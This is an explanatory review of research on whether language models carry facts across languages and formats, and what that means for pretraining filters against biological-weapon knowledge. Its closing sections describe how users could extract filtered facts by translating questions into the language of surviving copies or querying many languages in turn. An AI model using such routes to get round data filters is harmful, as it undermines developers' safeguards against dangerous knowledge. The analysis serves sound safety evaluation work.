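# Do larger language models share facts across languages and formats, and what does it mean for data filtering?

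## What it means for a model to share a fact across languages and formats

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, and it learns most of the facts it can state from its training text. Some facts appear in that text in dozens of languages, while others appear in only one language, only in a table, or only in the wording of one specialist field. Researchers call it knowledge transfer when a model learns a fact in one language or format and can then use it in another. Transfer matters to people who use models in smaller languages, because much of what they want to know is on the web only in English. It also matters to developers who try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting text about it before training. Deleting the English articles does little good if the model learns the same facts from the remaining Russian ones.

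*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), a test of transfer between languages, gives the example of Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. This fact appears often on German web pages and hardly ever on pages in other languages, so a model asked in German who dubs Pitt will probably answer correctly. To answer correctly in Hindi, the model has to draw on what it learned from German text. German is the source language, in which the model learned the fact, and Hindi is the target language, in which someone asks for it.

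### Training, tokens and exposures

A model learns most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Software splits a very large body of text, the corpus, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. A model's scale is its number of parameters, which developers usually increase along with the amount of data and computation.

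Each language has a token space, the set of tokens used to represent its text. English shares many tokens with Spanish but almost none with Arabic, and at the start of training nothing connects the Arabic token for "bicycle" with the English one.

To test whether a model knows a fact, researchers usually break the fact into a subject (Brad Pitt), a relation (has as his German dubbing voice) and an object (Tobias Meister), then give the model the subject and relation and ask for the object. Each statement of the fact in the training data is one exposure. Exposures are hard to count in a real corpus. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts one whenever the subject and object occur in the same sentence, even if the sentence does not express the relation, so a sentence saying that Pitt and Meister had dinner would count. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and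 colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing facts ("Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles") and inserting a chosen number of paraphrases into the corpus.

Models learn facts gradually, so there is no clear point at which a fact has been learned. Each exposure raises the fact's probability a little and later training dilutes the gain, as Chang, Park and colleagues found in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). Frequency therefore matters a lot. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact occurs in the corpus strongly predicts recall in every language it examined. But in *LMEnt* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters still learned about 8 percent of the facts that occurred one to ten times and forgot roughly 5 percent of those that occurred more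 than a thousand times. That study used a generous standard, counting a fact as learned if the model correctly answered a single question about it.

All of this concerns parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from its parameters without consulting a document or search engine. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, answered 35 percent of the questions correctly across languages from memory, and 94 percent when Goldman and colleagues put the source-language passage in the prompt. They also distinguish knowledge from skill. If a model learns to summarise from English examples and can then summarise Korean text, it has transferred a skill, but this is no evidence that it can recall in Korean a fact that appeared only in its English training data.

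### How a pretraining filter works and what it misses

A pretraining filter removes text on an unwanted subject, the forget domain, from the corpus before training. The fullest public description of one is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Their forget domain was biology that is relevant to biological weapons but not hazardous in itself. They used another language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers in that domain, and after a second round of checks they kept a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further inspection. These made up about 92 percent of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. The milder version sent them to a classifier,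 a small model trained on labelled examples, which scored each for unwanted content, and kept those with low scores.

Such a filter can miss unwanted text or flag harmless text. Recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of flagged text that is unwanted. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist reached a recall of about 98 percent at a precision of 44 to 58 percent, so around half of what it flagged in their tests was harmless. The model trains on missed copies of unwanted text as it does on any other text. *DETER* (2026) makes the same point about a method that adds a second defence by training the model against the texts the filter caught. Missed copies are absent from that set too, so the defence covers them only if its effect generalises.

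*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why filters miss text. Good labels are expensive at the size of a pretraining corpus, so developers fall back on keywords and light classifiers. Unwanted passages sit inside otherwise harmless documents, and many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses. The embedded passages matter because models can pick up capabilities from short stretches of text, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents has to throw away a lot of good text to catch them.

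The 98 percent is a recall figure for scientific papers and papers rewritten in other forms, and shouldn't be read as recall on the web at large. The labelled examples that O'Brien and colleagues started from were almost all scientific papers, and they acknowledge that the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and added web pages with machine-made labels. But the web pages came from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could hardly miss them. The published recall rates imply the same number of misses, just under 200, with and without the web pages. The main corpus was also in English. The number of copies missed at a given recall depends on how common the subject is in the corpus.

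### The argument about missed copies

Shilov and colleagues put the worry briefly. Larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example, and so even a small amount of mislabelled text might give rise to a dangerous capability. Add the possibility of transfer, and the argument becomes more ambitious:

1. Filters leave some copies of the unwanted text in the corpus.
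2. A model can use a fact in languages, wordings and layouts in which it never met that fact.
3. This ability grows with model scale.
4. Therefore one missed copy, in any form, may be enough to teach a large model what the filter should have withheld.

Research on contamination, where questions from a public test end up in the training data and inflate the score, gives the idea some plausibility. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), researchers trained several models on Arabic translations of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The models' scores on the English original changed, but detection methods built around English showed little sign of contamination. Gemma and LLaMA improved with more exposure, while Mistral improved at first and then got worse.

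However, the argument also needs the premise that a model can learn a fact from very few exposures, or even one. Even if filters miss copies and facts carry over from one form to another, more readily in larger models, one copy is not enough unless the model can learn the fact from it.

The evidence for that premise is thin. Chang and colleagues found small gains that later training dilutes, which suggests that a single exposure does little, though the rare facts that models retained in *LMEnt* show that a handful can sometimes be enough. On scale, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how often a subject and object must occur together before a model represents their relation internally in a simple, linear way. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer co-occurrences than one with 1 billion. That fits the claim about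 sample efficiency, but the paper declines to draw conclusions from only three models, and a model that represents a relation linearly may still answer incorrectly. Shilov and colleagues also cite work in which small amounts of maliciously crafted text changed a model's behaviour, but attackers design such text to have an effect, unlike a stray paragraph from a textbook. Gaber and colleagues' invented facts don't settle the matter either, since the smallest nonzero dose they gave in a language was 20 exposures.

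The premises also interact. If an exposure in Russian helps a model answer an English question 5 percent as much as an exposure in English, then missing about twenty Russian copies has the same effect as missing one English copy. The word "one" in the conclusion therefore looks too strong. But filters don't miss text at random. A blocklist that misses one Russian article on a subject will probably miss most of the others, leaving them in the training data. This is the more realistic danger for a developer, and it doesn't depend on any premise about single exposures.

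### What studies measure when they report transfer

The claim that transfer grows with scale is harder to assess than it looks, because studies use the word for different quantities.

Some papers report accuracy in the target language, such as the share of questions in Hindi that the model answers correctly. This is easy to measure, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model carried the fact over from another language. It may have seen the fact in Hindi, or it may have guessed. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model trained without any Persian text still scored 26 to 31 percent on Persian multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing would give 20 percent. The paper uses such scores as its baseline instead of 20 percent.

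Others report the transfer rate: of the facts that the model answers correctly in the source language, the share that it also answers correctly in the target language. Goldman and colleagues call this the transfer score and set it beside what they call overall success, the share of all questions that the model gets right in both languages. A simple identity connects them:

overall success = accuracy in the source language × transfer rate

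Overall success can therefore rise because the model knows more, because it transfers a larger share of what it knows, or both. Goldman and colleagues point out that a model can know almost nothing and still score very well on the transfer rate if it repeats its few correct answers in every language.

Gaber and colleagues' cross-lingual equivalence score (CL_eq) measures how much one exposure to a fact in another language improves accuracy, as a percentage of the improvement from one exposure in the language of the question. A score of 100 percent means both exposures help equally, and 0 percent means the exposure in the other language doesn't help. Computing the score requires knowing how many times each fact appeared in each language during training, so in practice researchers have to insert the facts themselves.

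This invented example has 100 facts and two models. None of the facts appeared in the target language, except in a side experiment, shown in the last three rows, where researchers added exposures in that language one at a time.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered in the source language | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, also answered in the target language | 10 | 30 |
| Transfer rate | 50% | 50% |
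| Gain in target-language accuracy from one exposure in the target language | 1 point | 3 points |
| Gain in target-language accuracy from one exposure in the source language | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Relative value of a foreign exposure | 10% | 10% |

Target-language knowledge has tripled, from 10 facts to 30, but the transfer rate is still 50 percent, and seeing a fact in another language still has a tenth of the effect of seeing it in the target language. Researchers could correctly report that transfer grows strongly with scale or that it does not grow at all, depending on which measure they used. Gaber and colleagues criticize earlier work for using absolute accuracy, which mixes gains in target-language ability with gains in transfer.

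The right measure depends on the question. The transfer rate and the relative value of a foreign exposure show whether a model unifies its knowledge, so that a fact learned once is available everywhere. By either measure, the larger model in the example is no more unified than the small one, though it can recall more facts. For leakage through a filter, the relevant measure is the absolute gain in target-language knowledge from each missed copy, because a person asking for dangerous information can use the answer regardless of what fraction of the model's knowledge transferred. In the example, that gain has tripled too, so a flat transfer rate is no reassurance to a developer who relies on a filter. High target-language accuracy in an ordinary, unfiltered model is also weak evidence of leakage, because that model may have been trained on hundreds of source-language copies of each fact, where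 a filter would have left two or three.

A constant transfer rate can also hide a change in unification. The larger model's 60 facts include 40 that the small model did not know, presumably the rarer ones. Suppose the larger model carries over 12 of the original 20 and 18 of the new 40. Its rate is then 60 percent on the facts that both models know, up from 50, and 45 percent on the new ones, but its overall rate is still 30 of 60, or 50 percent. The improvement shows only when the models are compared on the same facts.

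The same measures apply to formats. The source is then a table or a particular wording instead of a language, and the target is a question with a different wording or layout. Good transfer between wordings does not guarantee good transfer between languages, however, because two English wordings of a fact usually share the tokens for the names of the subject and object, while an English and an Arabic sentence may have no tokens in common.

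## Tests of released models in several languages

Outsiders can usually do little more with a released model than ask it questions and mark the answers. They can't count exposures, so they can't compute a cross-lingual equivalence score, and they need another way to infer which language the model learned a fact in. The ECLeKTic test, the source of the example about Brad Pitt's German voice, uses Wikipedia for this.

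### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Goldman and colleagues built the test from the July 2023 Wikipedias in 12 languages. Seven use the Latin alphabet (English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), and five use other scripts (Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mandarin Chinese). They sampled 100 articles from each Wikipedia, choosing only articles that had no counterpart in the other 11 languages and at least 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions about science or other general knowledge and added the context a foreign reader would need, for example by changing "Ambev" to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". After translation, which other annotators checked, 384 questions remained, each in all 12 languages. Of these, 64 came from Hindi articles and only 16 from German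 ones.

The design depends on Wikipedia coverage reflecting the rest of the web. If only the German Wikipedia has an article on a subject, Goldman and colleagues assume that other German pages also discuss it, so the facts appear many times in a model's German training data. They also assume that pages in the other languages rarely mention it.

Goldman and colleagues report overall success (correct in both languages) and the transfer rate as averages over the target languages. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is given the Wikipedia passage and grades the answers. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) uses the same two scores for facts that a model learns in one language after pretraining.

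Of the eight models in the original paper, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success (41.6 percent), with a transfer rate of 65.0 percent. GPT-4o had a slightly higher transfer rate (67.0 percent) but lower overall success (38.8 percent). Dividing overall success by the transfer rate gives accuracy in the source language, about 64 percent for Gemini and 58 percent for GPT-4o. Smaller open models scored far lower on both measures. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, had an overall success of 8.7 percent and a transfer rate of 40.3 percent, and OLMo 2, with 7 billion, had 1.6 and 17.2 percent.

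Shortly afterwards, Goldman and colleagues reported 52.6 percent overall success and a 77.0 percent transfer rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an accuracy of about 68 percent in the source language, only 4 points above its predecessor's. Most of the improvement therefore came from carrying over a larger share of what the model knew. But Google does not disclose the size of either model, and the two may differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

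Transfer rates also varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, they ranged from 23.5 percent (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100 percent (German to Indonesian). Each pair was tested on very few questions, but it is clear enough overall that facts transfer more easily between languages that share a script. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but uses the Latin alphabet, and facts transfer between it and those languages about as well as they do among the European languages themselves. The rate also depended on direction, with facts from Hindi articles reaching other languages 78.6 percent of the time and facts from other languages reaching Hindi 59.6 percent of the time.

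More specific prompts can recover some facts that fail to transfer across languages. When Goldman and colleagues named the source language in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success rate rose from 34.5 to 41.4 percent. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article in its original language raised it to 47.4 percent. A general suggestion to draw on other languages had almost no effect. The title may help because it contains the subject's name as it appeared in the training data. Testing a filtered model with one plain question therefore understates what a persistent user could extract.

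### Does transfer grow with model size?

The effect of size is easiest to study within a single family of models, because the developer will have trained them in similar ways. Goldman and colleagues tested all seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. Overall success rose with almost every increase in size. The transfer rate climbed quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points over a further fivefold increase. Above 14 billion, most of the gain in overall success came from models getting more facts right in the source language. Goldman and colleagues write in their introduction that bigger models do not transfer more in relative terms, but this is only roughly true of the large models and does not hold for the small ones, whose transfer rate rose a lot with size.

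*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the transfer rate may overstate how well larger models transfer facts between languages. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on three tries out of ten. Suppose a model gets each question right half of the time in every language. It has no language gap, yet its transfer rate is 50 percent, because half of its correct answers in the source language will by chance be paired with a wrong answer in the target language. A model that answers correctly more often therefore gets a higher transfer rate, even if it is no better at transferring facts between languages.

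They propose a Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score instead. They put each question to the model ten times in every language and record the share of correct answers in the source language, *s*, and the average share in the target languages, *t*. Then they fit a line through the results for all questions:

*t* = *m* × *s*

The slope *m* is the HAT score. At 100 percent, the model is as reliable in the target languages as in the source language. At 60 percent, if the model always gets a fact right in the source language, it gets that fact right about 60 percent of the time in the target languages.

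Bajpai and colleagues ran ECLeKTic on 20 models. The table gives half of them, with all scores in percent.

| Model | Accuracy in target languages | Transfer rate | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 4.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9.6 | 45.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 15.2 | 56.2 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 19.8 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
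| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |

These scores cannot be compared with the 2025 ones because Bajpai and colleagues used a different prompt and let three models vote on each answer.

In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy in the target languages more than quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, while the HAT score rises by about a third and stops rising at 12 billion parameters. Even that rise is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals overlap, at 35 to 61 for the smallest model and 58 to 70 for the largest. The contrast is clearer in OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models. The larger one gains 7 points in accuracy and 7.5 in transfer rate, but only 2 in HAT score, which is within the margin of error. Its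 improvement therefore comes mostly from recalling facts more reliably. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that transfer does improve with size, though much more slowly than raw accuracy suggests.

Models differ more between families than within them. GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters is slightly less accurate in the target languages than Gemma 3 with 27 billion, yet its HAT score is 16 points higher. Bajpai and colleagues suspect that how a developer trains a model matters more than its size. Reasoning before answering may also explain some of the differences. With reasoning switched off, the transfer rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 66 to 45 percent.

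Bajpai and colleagues split the models by when their training data end. The median HAT score on ECLeKTic was 65 percent for models with data ending before January 2025 and 75 percent for later ones. This difference is not clear evidence of progress over time, because several of the later models reason before they answer. Some may also have trained on ECLeKTic itself, which has been public since 2025, or on Wikipedia articles that volunteers have translated since the July 2023 snapshot.

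Like the transfer rate, the HAT score doesn't compare models on the same facts, so obscure facts that only the larger Gemma models have learned could hide an improvement on the familiar ones.

### Agreement between languages

An older approach is to translate one set of questions into many languages and see whether a model's answers agree. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) introduced a measure of this agreement called RankC. For each question, the model ranks a list of candidate answers, and RankC measures how much its rankings in two languages overlap, with the most weight on the top candidates. The score doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that made the same mistakes in every language would score well. Qi and colleagues found that models often answer equivalent questions differently in different languages.

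In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) studied how agreement between languages changes with model size, using Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. Their main test of knowledge was mMMLU, a human-translated version of the MMLU exam in 15 languages. They also used a reading test in 122 languages and a common-sense test in 10. They measured consistency as the rank correlation between a model's rankings of the answer options in two languages, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also calculated what share of the questions a model answered correctly in one language it also answered correctly in another.

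The larger models were more accurate, but gained little in consistency or transfer for their size. In one place, Lim and colleagues even describe the larger models' predictions as less consistent. For reference, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered 47.8 percent of mMMLU questions correctly, averaged over languages. Its consistency was 0.42, and 66 percent of the answers it got right in one language were also right in another.

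Only some of that 66 percent overlap can be transfer. If a model's answers in two languages were independent, about 48 percent of the questions it got right in the first language would still be right in the second, because it gets 48 percent of all questions right in the second. Some questions are also easy in every language, which raises the overlap further. And MMLU covers school and professional subjects that people write about in all major languages, so a model may have learned the same fact separately in several of them. ECLeKTic was designed largely to avoid this problem.

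The consistency score can understate agreement between languages because it covers the order of the wrong options as well as the choice of the right one. If a model always picks the correct one of four options in both languages but orders the other three at random, its consistency score is 0.6, although a user would see perfect agreement. The more questions a model gets right, the more its score depends on how it ranks the wrong options. Lim and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that larger models do not give the same set of responses in all languages, but weaker evidence that they fail to share facts.

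### Correct answers without transfer

A model that correctly answers one of ECLeKTic's German questions in Hindi may have learned the answer from Hindi text instead of German text. The training data of most released models are secret, and a subject with no article in the Hindi Wikipedia may still appear in Hindi news reports, forums or film databases. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge this and call Wikipedia a proxy. The error could also grow with model size. If larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact, a few Hindi pages might be enough for a large model but not for a small one. The large model would then seem to transfer more between languages when it had only learned more from Hindi text.

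A second version of the test partly checks whether stray pages in the target language produced most of the correct answers. Goldman and colleagues wrote 964 questions from articles that were among the most viewed in their own language in April 2023, and asked each one only in languages whose Wikipedias lacked the article. Popular subjects are more likely to have spread across the web, so if stray pages were the main source of correct answers, the transfer rate should have risen sharply. Gemini 2.0 Pro's rate rose from 65.0 to 67.8 percent, GPT-4o's barely changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open models did worse than on the first version. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because Gemini's accuracy in the source language, calculated as before, was lower on the popular subjects (54 against 64 percent). That suggests that many page views in one month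 don't mean a model has learned a subject well.

Guessing is harder to rule out. One ECLeKTic question is about which country the radio station AFN Bremerhaven was located in. Anyone who knows that Bremerhaven is a German city can answer it without having heard of the station. The annotators also made some guesses easier by adding context, such as describing Ambev as Brazilian. These guesses tend to work in every language, so the test counts them as successful transfer. They help explain why *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, a multiple-choice study in Persian, set its baseline above random chance.

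About a fifth of ECLeKTic's questions ask for a year, which a model can rarely guess from a name. Bajpai and colleagues used these questions to check their automatic judges, and found an accuracy of 31.4 percent in the source languages and 23.2 percent in the target languages. So even when guessing was difficult, accuracy in the target languages was about three quarters of that in the source languages. Years may transfer more easily than other facts, though, because most languages write them with the same digits.

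### A model with searchable training data

The developers of the OLMo family of models publish the training corpus along with each model, which removes most of the uncertainty about training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* followed a 7-billion-parameter version through its training on Dolma, a mostly English corpus. The researchers tested saved copies of the model from the start of training to step 400,000, when it had processed about 1.7 trillion tokens. They asked for 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in which each fact's subject and object occurred together.

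By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it was 0.93 across all languages. English recall had reached about 80 percent after only 50,000 steps. Recall in most other languages stayed far below that, and the facts the model recalled in them were almost always ones it also recalled in English.

The model also recalled some facts in languages where they were rare. To find these facts, the researchers chose the document count in each language that best separated recalled facts from the rest, then collected the recalled facts below that threshold. They found 7 in English and between 134 (French) and 384 (Catalan) in each of the other languages. They attribute the recall in other languages to transfer from English, where most of these facts are common.

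However, "rare" facts in Arabic can occur in hundreds or thousands of documents, because the best threshold was 3,485 documents for Arabic, compared with 108 for English. Of the 210 facts the model recalled in Arabic, 209 fell below the threshold. The Arabic threshold correctly classified 83 percent of facts as recalled or not, but this is weak evidence for the role of frequency. The model failed to recall about 82 percent of the facts in Arabic, so predicting that it never recalls anything would have been almost as accurate. The correlation across languages is better evidence that frequency plays a role.

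Another reason for doubt is that the surprising successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a country lies in or a person's religion. In Arabic, Chinese and other languages with non-Latin scripts, they also involved musical instruments and manufacturers. The researchers read this as a sign that named entities transfer easily. Guessing could also explain it, since there are only a few continents and a model that has learned a little about a country will often pick the right one.

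Two further observations support transfer. In languages that don't use the Latin script, none of these facts had an answer spelled the same as in English, so the model can't just have copied the English word. The model's internal representations of a question and its English translation were also more similar for questions it got right than for equally rare ones it got wrong. But the questions it got wrong also grew closer to their English translations during training, and the model still couldn't answer them.

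The study covers only one model size, so it shows the effect of more training but not of more parameters. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model could recall over 60 percent of these rare facts within the first 20,000 steps. Recall then levelled off or grew slowly, although the model went on to train on about twenty times as much text. Recall in Spanish, which shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English, kept improving for longer.

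## Reaching a fact by changing the language of the question or by reasoning

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. If it answers correctly in German but wrongly in Hindi, it has stored the fact but fails to recall it when asked in Hindi. If it answers wrongly in both languages, the answers alone aren't enough to tell which problem it has. A developer who filters a corpus wants the fact to be absent, because if the model has stored it, someone could still find a question that gets the model to recall it.

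### Stored facts and recalled facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the text. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's answers to either task were correct. To test recall, they removed the article and required the model to pass four questions, two asking for the object of the fact and two for its subject. In one of their examples, the first concert of the band Oasis, a question can ask for the club or, in reverse, for the band.

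The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages but could recall 63.3 percent of those, compared with 84.6 percent for the most-visited fifth. Part of these gaps comes from the unequal standards. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of the four questions would pass all four for only 66 percent of facts.

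Larger models stored many more facts, but their recall did not improve as much. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. The share that a model had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning grew to as much as 40 percent.

In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering brought out 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but not recalled directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why reasoning helps even with questions that need no deduction. It replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, so extra computation helps even when the text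 adds no information. The content of real reasoning also helps, because the model writes down related facts that lead it to the answer. When some of those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Models also don't reason about facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can teach a model to recall more of the facts it already stores.

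### Scripts and names

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, examined why recall fails between languages. They tested five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages. They then used a regression to estimate how much each of several factors changed the chance of a correct answer. The factors were the model, the source language, the model's score on a reading test in the question's language, and whether the source and target languages were the same, belonged to one family or shared a script.

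Asking a question in the same script as the source text raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Asking in a language from the same family made no statistically significant difference, and neither did asking in the source language. So a fact from Spanish text is about as easy to reach in Indonesian as in Spanish, after allowing for how well the model reads Indonesian. The script mattered even though the models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question.

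Part of the problem seems to be how names are spelled in different scripts. When Bandarkar and colleagues made models begin their reasoning with the question's key name in its original spelling, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the rest, averaged over three models. For the larger of two Qwen3 models, this closed more than a third of the accuracy gap between the two groups of questions. But obscure names often have no settled spelling in another script, so a translator may have garbled some of them. Supplying the original name would fix those errors too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from helping the model and how much from correcting the question.

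They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about whether a strange name might be a distorted version of a familiar one, such as "Dzeelda" for the video game Zelda. The smaller Qwen3 model improved from 18.1 to 18.9 percent on ECLeKTic. The gain is small, but the examples were meant to teach a way of reasoning rather than the facts in the test, so it supports the conclusion that models sometimes contain a fact but fail to retrieve it.

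Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, doubt that there is much of a barrier between languages. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, the subject of an article found only in the Hindi Wikipedia, was established. In Hindi, the model confidently gave the correct year, 1992. Its answers in other languages scattered around 1992, whereas they should have been arbitrary years if the model could reach the fact only in Hindi. When they pooled ten answers per language for each question in ECLeKTic, they could no longer distinguish the source-language answers from the target-language ones for about 90 percent of questions. Their measure of similarity may count some near misses as matches, so 90 percent could be too high. They agree, though, that the spelling of names contributes to the gap, since keeping names in their original spelling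 closed 60 to 70 percent of it for Gemini 2.0 models.

If they are right, a user may not need to change the language. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer would often be enough.

### Moving the question into another language

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of doing this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, using six models and 17 languages. They always wrote the prompt in the language of the question. A Japanese prompt, for example, would tell the model to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back into Japanese. The table gives their detailed results on ECLeKTic, averaged over its 12 languages.

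| What the model does | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Answers directly | 38.4 |
| Reasons first, in the language of the question | 44.6 |
| Goes through English | 47.6 |
| Goes through the source language, which the researchers supply | 51.0 |
| Works out the likely source language, then goes through it | 53.1 |
| Makes 13 attempts in the language of the question and combines them | 50.6 |
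| Makes 13 attempts, choosing the language each time, and combines them | 59.3 |

Extra computation explains only some of the gain, because changing the language added almost 9 points between the two rows with 13 attempts each. English was not the best language to go through. One Italian question asked where the Argentine legal scholar Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. Going through English, the model gave a sensible but wrong answer, the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language, it reasoned that the name was Hispanic, switched to Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

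Some of the improvement may come from better recall of facts that are available in more than one language. Diskind and colleagues also used CLIKE, a test in 13 languages whose facts appear in the Wikipedia of every language tested. Accuracy rose from 54.6 to 70.4 percent when the model first worked out the likely source language. Changing the language can therefore help a model recall facts that were probably already in its training data in the language of the question.

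Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, asked models questions in one language and told them to think in another. They machine-translated 3,871 multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 71.7 percent of the Chinese questions correctly in Chinese and 61.2 percent in English. Telling it to think in Chinese and answer in English raised the English figure to 64.4 percent. GPT-4o mini gained only 0.3 points. On the Arabic questions, two of the four models did better in English than in Arabic.

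Poor translation could account for some of the 10-point drop in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tested 23 models on regional knowledge, warns that poor translation could also be why a model answers some questions correctly only in the original language. The 3-point recovery is more convincing because only the instruction changed, not the English wording of the questions. *INCLUDE-2.0* labels questions "knowledge-dark" when the models as a group do no better than chance in either language. These questions are more likely to reflect missing knowledge than those that models get wrong only in English.

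### Why weak transfer does not protect a filtered model

Suppose a filter removes every English text about the railways of one Portuguese district but leaves several hundred pages in Portuguese. The model then answers English questions about these railways badly, and a developer who tests it only in English may conclude that the filter worked. But a user can translate the question into Portuguese and translate the answer back. This works even if the model doesn't share the fact across languages, because it recalls the fact in the language it learned it in. The model itself or any other program can do the translation, since translating the question doesn't require knowing the answer.

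*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* found that an English–Persian model transferred to Persian only a small fraction of what it had learned in English. This gap would do very little to keep the knowledge from Persian speakers, since they could ask in English.

A low transfer rate therefore makes a fact less convenient to reach, but doesn't remove it. Filtering protects the developer only if the model never stores the fact in any language. Transfer still matters when no single language has enough surviving copies for the model to learn the fact, because exposures in several languages might add up.

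In Diskind and colleagues' tests, the user didn't need to know which language the surviving copies were in. The model did slightly better, by 2 points, when it worked out the language than when the researchers supplied it, though the advantage may come from the extra reasoning. Piratla and colleagues got a similar result without finding the source language. They added five translations of the question to the prompt, none of them in the script of the source language, and GPT-5's overall success rose from 50.9 to 54.8 percent.

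But ECLeKTic makes the language easy to guess. Its questions are about local subjects, and a name like Stiglitz's, with two Spanish given names, points to Spanish. The melting point of gallium isn't tied to any particular language. If a filter had removed most texts about gallium, the language of the remaining ones would depend on which texts the filter missed, not on the subject, and Diskind and colleagues did not test whether a model can guess that language. A user could still try every language in turn, and a simple program would need only a hundred queries to cover a hundred languages. In their experiments, going through each language on a fixed list and combining the answers gave 54.0 percent, well above the 38.4 percent for asking directly.

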